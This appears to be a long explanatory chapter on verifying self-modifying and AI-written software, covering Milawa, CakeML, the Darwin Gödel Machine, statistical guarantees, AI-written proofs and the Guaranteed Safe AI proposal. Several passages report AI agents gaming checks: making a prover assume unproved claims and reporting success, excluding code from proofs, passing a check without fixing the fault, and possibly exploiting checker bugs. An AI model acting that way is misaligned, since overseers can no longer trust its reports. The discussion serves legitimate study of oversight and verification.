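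Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares looked for agents that could keep the same theory indefinitely. In 2014 they showed that a careless solution can cause the opposite problem, which they called the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will, and that whatever tomorrow's version proves is true. It concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none presses the button.

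In a 2015 review they described a *suggester–verifier* design, in which a powerful but untrusted component proposes actions with proofs and a simple component checks them. Under this design, the system can't take a good action if the suggester has no proof for it. The obstacle also remains for a verifier that has to approve its own replacement. In the same year Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used the proof assistant HOL4 to implement *model polymorphism*, a technique for verifying systems that can replace themselves. The technique requires the strong assumption that there is an infinite hierarchy of *large cardinals*, which are infinite sets so big that standard set theory can't prove they exist.

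Agents that don't require proof may avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties from one version to the next, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls *tiling*.

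A reader's comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes a simpler approach, in which every agent must act only on proofs in one fixed theory and build only successors that obey the same rule. The drawback, as the commenter notes, is that the agents could never improve their logic. Program verifiers routinely work under this restriction.

### A fixed specification and a fixed checker

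Suppose a program that searches lists keeps rewriting itself to run faster. People write a specification S and choose a proof checker, and the program can't alter either. The checker accepts the first version only with a proof that it refines S, and each later version only with a proof that it refines the version before it. Because refinement is transitive, every version refines S.

No version has to prove that the checker's logic is sound. The people outside the chain rely on that logic, as users of seL4 rely on Isabelle's. S describes what a search program must return and doesn't mention what anyone can prove, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

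The harder case is a system that replaces the checker too. Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, does this. It starts with a simple proof checker, in a kernel of 1,700 lines, which accepts only proofs that spell out every elementary step. A user can install a different checker with a command called `switch`, but only after proving a *fidelity claim* about it:

```
if    the new checker accepts a proof of φ
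then  the original checker would accept some proof of φ
```

The fidelity claim is only that the new checker proves nothing the original couldn't. Unlike line 2 of A's argument, it doesn't state that φ is true. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a theory from proving the fidelity claim. Kookamara's *Milawa* adds that the original checker is short enough for people to verify by the ordinary "social process" of mathematics, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought program proofs would never go through.

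The second checker accepts 26 extra rules as single steps. One of them goes from "A or B" to "B or A", which the original checker accepts only as a short derivation:

```
1. A or B             given
2. (not A) or A       a basic rule
3. B or A             from 1 and 2, by another basic rule
```

Davis showed that the new rule is safe by writing a function that turns any use of it into this derivation, and proving that the function always works. The original checker verified the second checker using 4,188 theorems, whose proofs took up 1.7 gigabytes. The second checker then verified the third, and so on up to the eleventh, which can carry out a whole automated proof search as one step. Anything a later checker accepts has an elementary proof, so each verification also holds for the original checker.

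Davis and Myreen measured what this gained by building the same proof for each level. The size is in millions of memory cells.

| Level | What the checker newly accepts | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary steps only | Not finished, with more than 25 gigabytes allocated | |
| 2 | Basic rules of logic | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 6 | Splitting a problem into cases | 426 | 46 minutes |
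| 9 | Simple rewriting of formulas | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 3 minutes |

Milawa can't prove that its own logic is sound, because of Löb's theorem. Davis and Myreen proved that the logic is sound using HOL4, which has a stronger logic. They also proved that the kernel follows the logic and that a specially written runtime executes the kernel correctly, down to x86 machine code. Their final theorem is that Milawa never proves a false statement, whatever checkers its users install. The work revealed two minor bugs in a kernel that many careful people had already read, though neither seemed to allow a proof of a false statement.

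Davis and Myreen say a sceptic could still doubt HOL4 and the computer that ran it, their model of the x86 processor, the operating system, and the definitions in the theorem.

### A compiler that compiled itself

Compilers raise a similar problem because developers usually compile a new compiler with an older one, which may introduce faults. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a worse possibility, a compiler that secretly inserts a back door into the programs it compiles, including every later version of itself. Nobody could find the back door in those versions by reading their source code.

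Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML*, avoided relying on an older compiler. Their compiler translates CakeML, a language based on Standard ML, into machine code. They proceeded in this order:

```
1. Define the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4,
   and prove that its output behaves as the source program should.
2. Translate that function into a CakeML program, with a proof
   that the program computes the function.
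3. Inside HOL4, apply the function to the program from step 2.
```

Step 3 produces low-level code for the compiler, and a verified translator turns that code into machine code. The theorem from step 1 covers every program, including the compiler, so the machine code correctly implements the compiler. HOL4 evaluated the function by logical inference, so the product contains no other compiler's output. However, HOL4 itself runs on software that another compiler produced, and that software remains in the trusted base.

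The theorem covers an interactive system that reads a program, compiles it, runs it and prints the results. The system prints only results that the definition of CakeML permits, and it runs forever only if the program should. It may also stop with a message that it has run out of memory.

### What these chains cannot do

A chain of this kind doesn't show that any new version is better. Davis and Myreen note that installing a checker that rejects every proof would be perfectly safe but useless. They learned that the higher levels were faster by measuring them. Davis, rather than Milawa, designed all the levels, and he and Myreen put about four person-years of programming and proof into Milawa and its runtime.

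The chain can't gain logical strength either. The eleventh checker can't prove anything that the first couldn't prove with enough time and memory. A user who needs a new axiom has to justify it from outside the chain.

Above all, the method needs a specification that stays correct as the programs change. This is a reasonable requirement for proof checkers and compilers, whose jobs are precise and stable. Nobody has such a specification for "a better coding agent", and researchers now let coding agents rewrite themselves.

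### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues keeps the idea of self-rewriting and replaces the proof with benchmark tests. It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The agent may rewrite its own Python code but not the language model. Each iteration has four steps:

```
1. Pick an agent from the archive, favouring high scores
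   and agents with few descendants.
2. The agent reads the records of its failures, proposes a change
   to its own code and makes the change.
3. Test the new agent on a benchmark.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.
```

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because a later change may build on them. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents.

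Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing part of a file and replacing exact strings. They also learned to try a task several times and pick the best result. Zhang and colleagues report that one SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in language model fees.

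The changes also improved performance with another model and on another benchmark. The runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make the changes. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score.

Two versions of the machine, each with one part disabled, did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. The other had no archive, so one bad change made later improvement harder.

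A higher score is a much weaker relation than refinement. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, the old agent solves tasks 1 to 10, and the new one solves tasks 11 to 35. The new agent scores 50 per cent against 20, but fails every task the old one solved. Scores are also noisy. For an agent with a true success rate of 40 per cent, the standard error on a sample of 60 tasks is about 6 percentage points. A gain of 30 points is far larger than that, but the difference between a parent and its child often isn't. In one experiment, a variant satisfied a check without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

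The agents couldn't rewrite the machine's archive or its rule for picking parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 successor by Zhang and others in which the procedure for modifying agents is also editable.

Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score can also be a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. Their system therefore guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). This measure is closer to the original target theorem, which also compared futures rather than present performance.

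### Statistical guarantees

Other successors try to recover some of the certainty of proof. The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues accepts a change only if fresh tests provide strong evidence that the new version's average score is higher. However, the risk of accepting a useless change grows as the system tries more of them. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a useless change, the chance of accepting at least one out of 40 could be as high as 87 per cent.

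Wu and colleagues therefore set a budget for the whole life of the system. With a total of 5 per cent, the permitted chance of error at attempt k can be:

```
0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

attempt 1     0.025
attempt 2     0.0083
attempt 3     0.0042
attempt 10    0.00045
```

These numbers never add up to more than 0.05, however many attempts there are. If each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is therefore at most 5 per cent. Unlike Schmidhuber's theorem, this guarantee covers only current scores on a stated task, so a change can pass even if it blocks better ones later.

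Later changes have to meet a stricter standard, so the system misses more good ones. In one calculation, a test limited to 512 observations would detect a modest improvement 29 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent significance level, but only 5 per cent of the time at the stricter level required for the tenth attempt.

In a trial with known correct answers, Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to a numerical program. When a quick screening test was the only check, 76.5 per cent of the sequences included at least one accepted change that did not improve the program. With the error budget, no sequence did, and the final program solved 77.7 per cent of its tasks instead of 75.8 per cent. This took about nine times as many test runs. But a simpler rule that applied the same 5 per cent standard to every change also made no errors, and it needed slightly fewer test runs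 than the error budget.

They also tried the method on an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the confirmation test, and the system adopted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but it showed no gain in the confirmation test, so the system rejected it.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, consider a lifetime limit on any error too strict. Their system, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that lower the score by at least a set tolerance ε. For example, a 5 per cent limit would allow an average of one such change in 20 accepted changes. TRUST also requires more evidence when it reuses test tasks, because later versions may have adapted to them. The guarantee assumes that the extra evidence is enough to correct for this adaptation.

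Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two sets of questions about texts and one set of programming problems, with two language models. When the system accepted every change that scored higher than the current version, 46 per cent of the accepted changes actually made it worse. With TRUST, the figure was 3 per cent. TRUST's average final gain was 24.8 percentage points, more than any other method's.

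Both systems depend on a part that the agent can't rewrite. Wu and colleagues place the test data, the scoring program and the record of the error budget in a protected layer, and any change to that layer needs a separate justification. The layer plays the same role as the fixed checker, but with statistical evidence in place of proof. They also describe two frameworks from 2026. SEA combines an error budget with a broader agent design, but there is no proof that the whole combination is safe. Safe Harness comes with derived guarantees for a limited number of updates.

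*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines whether a self-modifying system can limit the forms it might take so that they remain statistically safe. A system free to take any form may do well on its tests but not on new cases.

### Drift over many small updates

A tolerance makes it easier to accept useful changes, but it also lets small losses accumulate, because approximate relations are not transitive. Suppose a system starts with a score of 80 per cent, the tolerance is 1 percentage point, and every update costs 0.9 points:

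```
updates     loss from the last version     score
0                                          80.0
1           0.9                            79.1
10          0.9                            71.0
50          0.9                            35.0
```

Every update is within the tolerance, so the share of unacceptable changes, as Gao and colleagues define it, is zero. The table shows the drift that the tolerance alone permits. TRUST didn't drift like this in their experiments, where its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged only 0.05 points, and they also prove a lower bound on the final gain. Regulators know the problem from medicine, where a series of products, each "not much worse" than the last, can end with one far worse than the first. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon of this *bio-creep* in medical software that changes after approval.

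Requiring every update to raise the benchmark score keeps the score from falling, but the agent's behaviour can still drift on requests the benchmark doesn't cover. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 kinds of request, of which the benchmark covers 1,000. Each update raises the score and also changes the agent's response to 90 of the other 9,000, so consecutive versions agree on 99 per cent of the kinds outside the benchmark. After 100 updates, the agent could respond differently to all 9,000. If the 90 were chosen at random each time, about 5,700 would have changed at least once.

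The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed standard. If no version may score more than 1 point below the original, the total loss can't exceed 1 point, however many updates there are. An exact requirement, such as "never delete a file without confirmation", also doesn't weaken over time if every version must satisfy it in full. But an improved system has to differ from the original in some ways, so its designers must decide beforehand which behaviours have to stay the same, and keep the tests for them out of the system's reach.

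## Software and proofs written by AI agents

In Milawa, a fixed checker decided whether to accept each new version, so it didn't matter who had proposed it. During 2026 several teams used the same arrangement for programs and proofs that AI agents had written:

```
people       state or approve a property S
AI agents    write a program C, and a proof that C has property S
checker      accepts the proof, or rejects it and reports an error
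```

After the checker rejects their work, the agents try again. In some projects the program already exists and the agents write only the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this work suits language models because the checker rejects any invented step before it can do harm.

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, points out that a guarantee from an independent checker doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the code. The report describes how Claude Code proved the correctness of one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. It used as a template the proof for a similar stage, which had taken human experts several months. The new proof took about 96 hours and has 7,800 lines, none of them written by a person. Claude Code found that the older argument about programs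 that run forever fails for the new stage, and it proved a counterexample. The new theorem therefore covers only programs that finish.

### A compression library and 105 million tests

The library lean-zip is a new version of zlib, which programs everywhere use to compress data. Ten AI agents wrote the code and its proofs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of the main theorems describes a round trip:

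```
for every block of data d smaller than 1 gigabyte,
and every compression level k,
    decompress(compress(d, k)) = d
```

Compressing data and then decompressing it therefore always returns the original. This property alone doesn't guarantee any compression, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with a malicious file that the compressor could never have produced.

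*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case knowing about the proofs made the Claude agent give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 executions, and added 48 handmade files based on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

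One was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, and the sum can wrap round:

```
n         =  2⁶⁴ − 1
n + 24    =  2⁶⁴ + 23,   which a 64-bit machine stores as 23
```

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program may read far more data into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header was enough to trigger the fault, which was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. Hoare warned about this kind of overflow in 1969. The fault was in the trusted base that lean-zip shares with other Lean programs.

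The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had not proved anything about. This code reads a file's size from the archive's header and requests that much memory without comparing that size with the size of the archive. A tiny archive whose header gives a file size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program.

Testers of CompCert had likewise found wrong code only outside the verified parts. However, the clean result for lean-zip is weak evidence that the round-trip theorem prevented bugs, because Lean's type system prevents many memory errors even in programs with no proofs. The agent gave the type system much of the credit.

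### An operating system kernel at the hardware level

MIT's xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that students extend in their coursework. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved a theorem about its kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Unlike the seL4 kernel, the xv6 kernel was not designed to be easy to verify. It runs on several processor cores at once and accepts interrupts even while kernel code is running.

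The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, running on a formal model of a RISC-V computer, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, supplied the model of a single core. That model breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as fetching it, translating the address it uses and checking for interrupts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, a disk, other devices and power failures. In the combined model, another core or a device can act between any two of these steps.

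At this level, a processor carries out steps until the power goes off, and there are no functions that start and finish. A Hoare triple describes what holds when code finishes, so the proof instead uses the statement "from this state, the processor can safely run forever", which has no postcondition. To prove this at the start of a function, one may assume that the processor can safely continue from the point the function returns to. Whoever proves the calling code must then justify that assumption.

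Going through every order in which eight cores and several devices might act would be hopeless. *Concurrent separation logic* avoids this by keeping track of who owns each piece of memory. In this logic, "count ↦ 5" means that the location `count` contains 5 and also that nobody else can read or change it. In an earlier example, two processes lost an update because both read a counter before either wrote to it. A lock prevents that, and the proof describes the lock with an invariant:

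```
either   the lock bit is 0, and the counter belongs to the lock
or       the lock bit is 1, and the counter belongs to
         whichever core took the lock
```

A core that changes the bit from 0 to 1 becomes the owner of the counter. It can then read the counter, add one and write the result back, and the proof of these steps can ignore all the other cores. The core must give up ownership before it resets the bit to 0. Every function, interrupt handler and device has a proof that follows the same rules, and a general theorem combines these proofs into a proof about the whole machine.

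The final theorem describes what a user sees on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can reply only with `hello world` or one of a specified set of errors, such as running out of memory. The theorem also covers several other commands, as well as files that survive a restart. A user can run an unverified program in a sandbox, where it may print anything but can't damage the kernel. If the user overwrites the command shell, the kernel stays safe, but the theorem no longer restricts what appears on the console.

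This theorem only limits the possible output, so a machine that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it does reply.

Claude Code helped write the proofs and the intermediate specifications, about 1.6 million lines of Rocq altogether. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the approach in detail and worked closely on the layers and abstractions. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, but they didn't need to inspect the proofs, because Rocq checks them. The xv6 project took 102 days from the first idea, whereas seL4's human-written proof took about 20 person-years. However, the theorems differ, and the xv6 project could build on an existing logic and processor model.

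The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also uncovered one in RISC-V International's model and another in the software that translates the model into Lean.

The xv6 proof covers several things that seL4's proof assumes are correct, including the boot code, the handwritten assembly code and the handling of stored address translations. It still depends on Rocq and on the model of the computer, and such models can be wrong, as the bug in the official processor model showed. It also assumes that each core's writes take effect in the order the core makes them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every program eventually makes progress, or that one program can't learn another's data.

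### Crash-free code in 123 libraries

Another project covered far more software but proved much less about each piece. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write security proofs about the machine code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. The researchers turned fuzz tests into theorems. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the test data to the library.

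According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Each proof covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, which is more than any fuzzer could try. There are 4.3 billion possible inputs of just four bytes, about 40 times the number of executions in the lean-zip study.

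Sources differ on how long the proofs are. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure in its title, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines of Rocq. Even 180 million lines would be more than 100 times the length of the xv6 proof, and far too many for people to check by reading.

Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Trying to prove a program correct tends to expose bugs, as it did with seL4, because a bug that violates the property being proved makes the theorem false, so the proof can't be completed.

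The guarantees apply only to the chosen entry points, running on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They don't extend to library functions that the tests never call, or to the same library compiled for an Intel or Arm processor, which is different machine code. Keles adds that the models of the processor and of Linux are large and need checking. The theorem also doesn't show that the library's output is correct, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could satisfy it.

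Agents can prove richer properties if people are willing to study a longer statement. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the machine code of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read old messages. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and no checker can confirm that those lines are right.

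### Bugs in the checker

Like HOL, Lean has a small core, called the *kernel*, that checks every proof. A *soundness bug* in the kernel lets it accept a proof of something false. One such proof is enough to make the kernel's checks worthless, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs within a week in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it, but only by running in the same process as the kernel. Lean (2026) notes that such a program already had more direct ways to make the system accept bad proofs. The bug didn't affect *comparator*, the recommended tool for checking proofs whose author may be dishonest.

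The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The proof contained no "sorry", Lean's marker for an unproved step, but it exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain definitions of data types. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

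Comparator alone didn't protect against this bug. Lean (2026) reports that nanoda, a separately written checker, didn't have it. But nanoda had a different bug, which its developers had just fixed, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. A second checker is still worth using, since an attacker then needs a fault in each. Lean (2026) argued in June that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

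Soundness bugs in a proof checker matter more when AI agents write the proofs. A person's honest mistake is unlikely to hit the exact gap in the checker's kernel, but an agent that tries thousands of approaches and keeps whatever the checker accepts may find the gap because exploiting it is easier than finding a valid proof. Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker was too optimistic about Lean. The damage is easy to repair, since anyone who has kept a proof can recheck it with the corrected kernel. A more ambitious remedy is to verify the checker itself, as Davis and Myreen did for Milawa. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have ported their xv6 development from Rocq to Lean, so it no longer depends on a single proof assistant.

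A proof can also mislead people when the kernel has no bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploited a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an enormously distant position, the function's mathematical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean can treat the result of running compiled code as an axiom, which let Trail of Bits prove that the same text was both empty and not empty. They then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. Readers can easily spot the trick by having Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on.

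### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

A perfect checker would still establish only the statement it received. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software in SPARK. An automatic prover called GNATprove confirmed 49,280 separate claims about the collection. One component handled SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections, in which both sides compute their keys by hashing four values joined together:

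```
the standard       HASH(K, H, X, session id)
the agent's code   HASH(K, X, H, session id)
```

The agent had swapped two of the values, and GNATprove still confirmed every claim. For this component, the claims only ruled out errors such as overflow and reading outside an array, and the code had none. The opening exchange with another computer also worked, because it doesn't depend on their order. The fault appeared when the software exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, which was written independently. A round-trip theorem like lean-zip's could have missed it too, since two copies of the agent's program would make the same swap and could still read each other's packets.

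Another component encoded messages for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed every proof and the official tests for that size, and only the tests for the larger sizes revealed the error.

The agents also changed what GNATprove had to prove. One agent couldn't prove some of the claims, so it made GNATprove assume them and then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, an agent instead excluded pieces of code from the proof. Philipp couldn't prohibit that completely, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. People therefore still had to review what the agents had excluded.

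Mathematicians face the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this example, written here in ordinary notation:

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,
    aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ
```

This version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would therefore reject any proof of it. If a mistake instead makes a statement too weak, Lean can accept a proof of it, and the reader gets no warning.

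Sometimes nobody has made a mistake, but readers assume the Lean code proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, including 290 whose main theorem was accompanied by Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, posed in 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

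Reading the statement can be a large job in itself. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and understanding the theorem requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification. Xena considered the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right.

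Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to name the properties verified, much as Cohn asked in the case of VIPER. CompCert and seL4 earned their reputations through peer review and years of use by other researchers. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of verified software perhaps a thousandfold, which is too much for that kind of scrutiny.

### The program and its author

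When the statement is right and the checker is sound, a theorem about xv6 or an image library is worth as much as if a person had proved it. But it remains a theorem about that program, and a claim about the model that wrote the proof would have a different form:

```
proved        for every input x,
                  the program behaves acceptably on x
not proved    for every request r,
                  what the model does in response to r is acceptable
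```

The checker filters out wrong proofs, so even if 999 out of 1,000 of a model's attempts are wrong, the one that passes is as good as a proof from a model that never makes mistakes. That proof is therefore little evidence of what the model does when nothing checks its work. In Philipp's project, agents produced thousands of valid proofs but also reported success after silencing claims they couldn't prove. A guarantee about the model would need a specification of acceptable behaviour and a theorem about the model's weights, and neural network verifiers are far from able to handle large language models.

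The theorem also doesn't cover what an agent does to prove it. Xena describes checking the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic's system generated for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first step was to sandbox the code, because AI-generated code could in principle delete the user's files when compiled.

A dishonest author can also exploit anything the proved statement leaves unspecified. For example, a login library could let in anyone who types a certain secret word and still have a valid proof that it exits normally on every input. To rule out this back door, the statement must also require that only an account's own password opens that account.

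## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A proof about a program that an AI wrote doesn't cover what the AI itself will do. In 2024 David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed a way to get guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. They called it *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three parts:

```
world model             a mathematical description of how the AI
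                        affects the outside world
safety specification    a mathematical description of which effects
                        are acceptable
verifier                a method that produces a certificate, which
                        others can check, that the AI satisfies the
                        specification according to the world model
```

The crosswind car already has all three. Its world model is the set of equations for the car, the wind and the sensor. Its specification is that the car stays on the road, and a neural network verifier and a proof assistant produce the proof. Dalrymple and his co-authors want the same for AI systems that are far more capable and affect much more than one car. As with VIPER, the certificate applies only to the model, and people have to judge separately whether the model matches the world.

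### Guarantees in the form of probabilities

Few useful actions are free of risk, so the guarantee is usually a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose an AI controls the outflow of a water tank, which overflows if the water rises 10 cm above its normal level. According to the world model, as long as the AI follows a certain rule, the level h rises by 1 cm in a third of all steps and falls by 1 cm in the rest. The certificate is a function B that measures danger:

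```
B(h) = 2^(h − 10)            so B = 1 when the tank overflows

average of B after one step
    =  1/3 × 2B(h)  +  2/3 × ½B(h)
    =  B(h)
```

B is never negative, and its average never rises. If the tank overflowed with probability q, the average of B would be at least q. The average starts at B(0), which is 1/1,024, so the probability that the tank ever overflows is at most about 0.1 per cent.

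Such a function can be hard to find but is easy to check. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann proposes letting AI systems search for these certificates while a small, trusted program checks them. Ammann directs the programme and is one of Dalrymple's co-authors.

The 0.1 per cent limit depends on the world model. If the water actually rises in half of all steps, the tank is certain to overflow eventually. A cautious modeller could allow any probability up to 0.4 that the water rises in a step. The function 1.5^(h − 10) then works for all these probabilities, and the limit becomes about 1.7 per cent. This guarantee is weaker but tolerates a larger error in the model.

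Dalrymple and his co-authors don't demand the same rigour everywhere. They grade each part on its own scale, roughly like this:

| Part | Bottom of the scale | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | A learned simulator or, better, a causal model that experts have audited | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics, or a guarantee that holds in every possible world |
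| Safety specification | None | Rules for one application | Everything that people want, in every context |
| Verifier | No guarantee | Tests and statistical estimates | A proof |

A project can combine different levels. A perfect proof about an unaudited simulator may be worth less than a statistical estimate from a model that experts trust.

### The claim that only proof gives control

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both co-authors of the 2024 proposal, had gone further in 2023. Their *Provably safe systems* calls proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In outline, they argue:

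```
1. An AI much more capable than its testers could exploit flaws
   they missed, or behave well only while they test it.
2. No intelligence, however great, can do what is mathematically
   impossible.
3. A simple program can check a proof, whoever found it.
4. So people can control such an AI only if they require proofs.
```

They suggest using AI to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code and proving the code correct. They also want hardware that runs only programs that come with a proof.

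Line 3 has held up well, since AI agents now write long proofs that small checkers can verify. Line 4 doesn't follow. An AI can't break a theorem, but it may act through something the formal model omits, as the Spectre attack did through the cache. Monitoring or restricted permissions might also keep an AI under control without any proof that they will. The argument does support the claim that only proof could *guarantee* control, and only as far as the formal model is accurate.

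### Screening DNA orders

A machine that makes DNA to order is a useful test of the proposal. Suppose an AI designs proteins for medicines and sends the DNA sequences to such a machine. People might want a proof that the machine never makes any sequence on a list of dangerous ones, or that the AI's orders never cause an outbreak of disease.

| | Never make a listed sequence | Never cause an outbreak |
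|---|---|---|
| World model | How the machine turns a digital order into DNA | Also what each sequence does in living cells, whether the product could infect people, how it would spread, and what the people who receive it would do |
| Specification | No DNA contains 50 consecutive letters that match a listed sequence | Filling an order raises the probability of an outbreak by at most one in a billion, compared with refusing it |
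| Proof | The software checks every stretch of 50 letters, and no order can reach the machine without passing the check | The limit holds for every order the AI might place and everything the recipients might do |

The proof about listed sequences is ordinary program verification. An order of n letters contains n − 49 stretches of 50 letters, and the software checks them in a loop. The invariant is "no stretch that starts before position i is on the list". It holds at the start, when i is 1, because there are no earlier stretches. Each pass checks one more stretch and either refuses the order or adds 1 to i. When i reaches n − 48, the loop has checked them all. A verified kernel could ensure that no other program can send commands to the machine. Engineers would still have to test whether the machine makes the DNA it is told to make.

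This theorem doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, or one that a customer divides between two suppliers. The outbreak specification covers both, but its world model would have to include much of biology and human behaviour. The specification follows a form given by Ammann, which limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, in this case refusing the order. Someone also has to choose the limit of one in a billion. Ammann lists as an open problem how the people affected should settle such limits, especially when they disagree.

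### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that guarantees like the one about outbreaks cannot be achieved. He wrote that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, depend on biology and societies too complex to model. Even a perfect model would need accurate starting conditions, and nobody can measure the complete state of one human body, let alone a population. He also doubted that AI would supply the missing models in time, since an AI that could build them might already be dangerous.

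Proponents reply that the model only has to cover the task. An AI that balances an electricity grid needs a model of the grid, and engineers already have good ones. Proponents also propose to handle ignorance conservatively, as in the cautious version of the water tank. The conservative rule for DNA would treat every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous. But new medicines often need unfamiliar sequences, so the machine would refuse much of the work it was built for.

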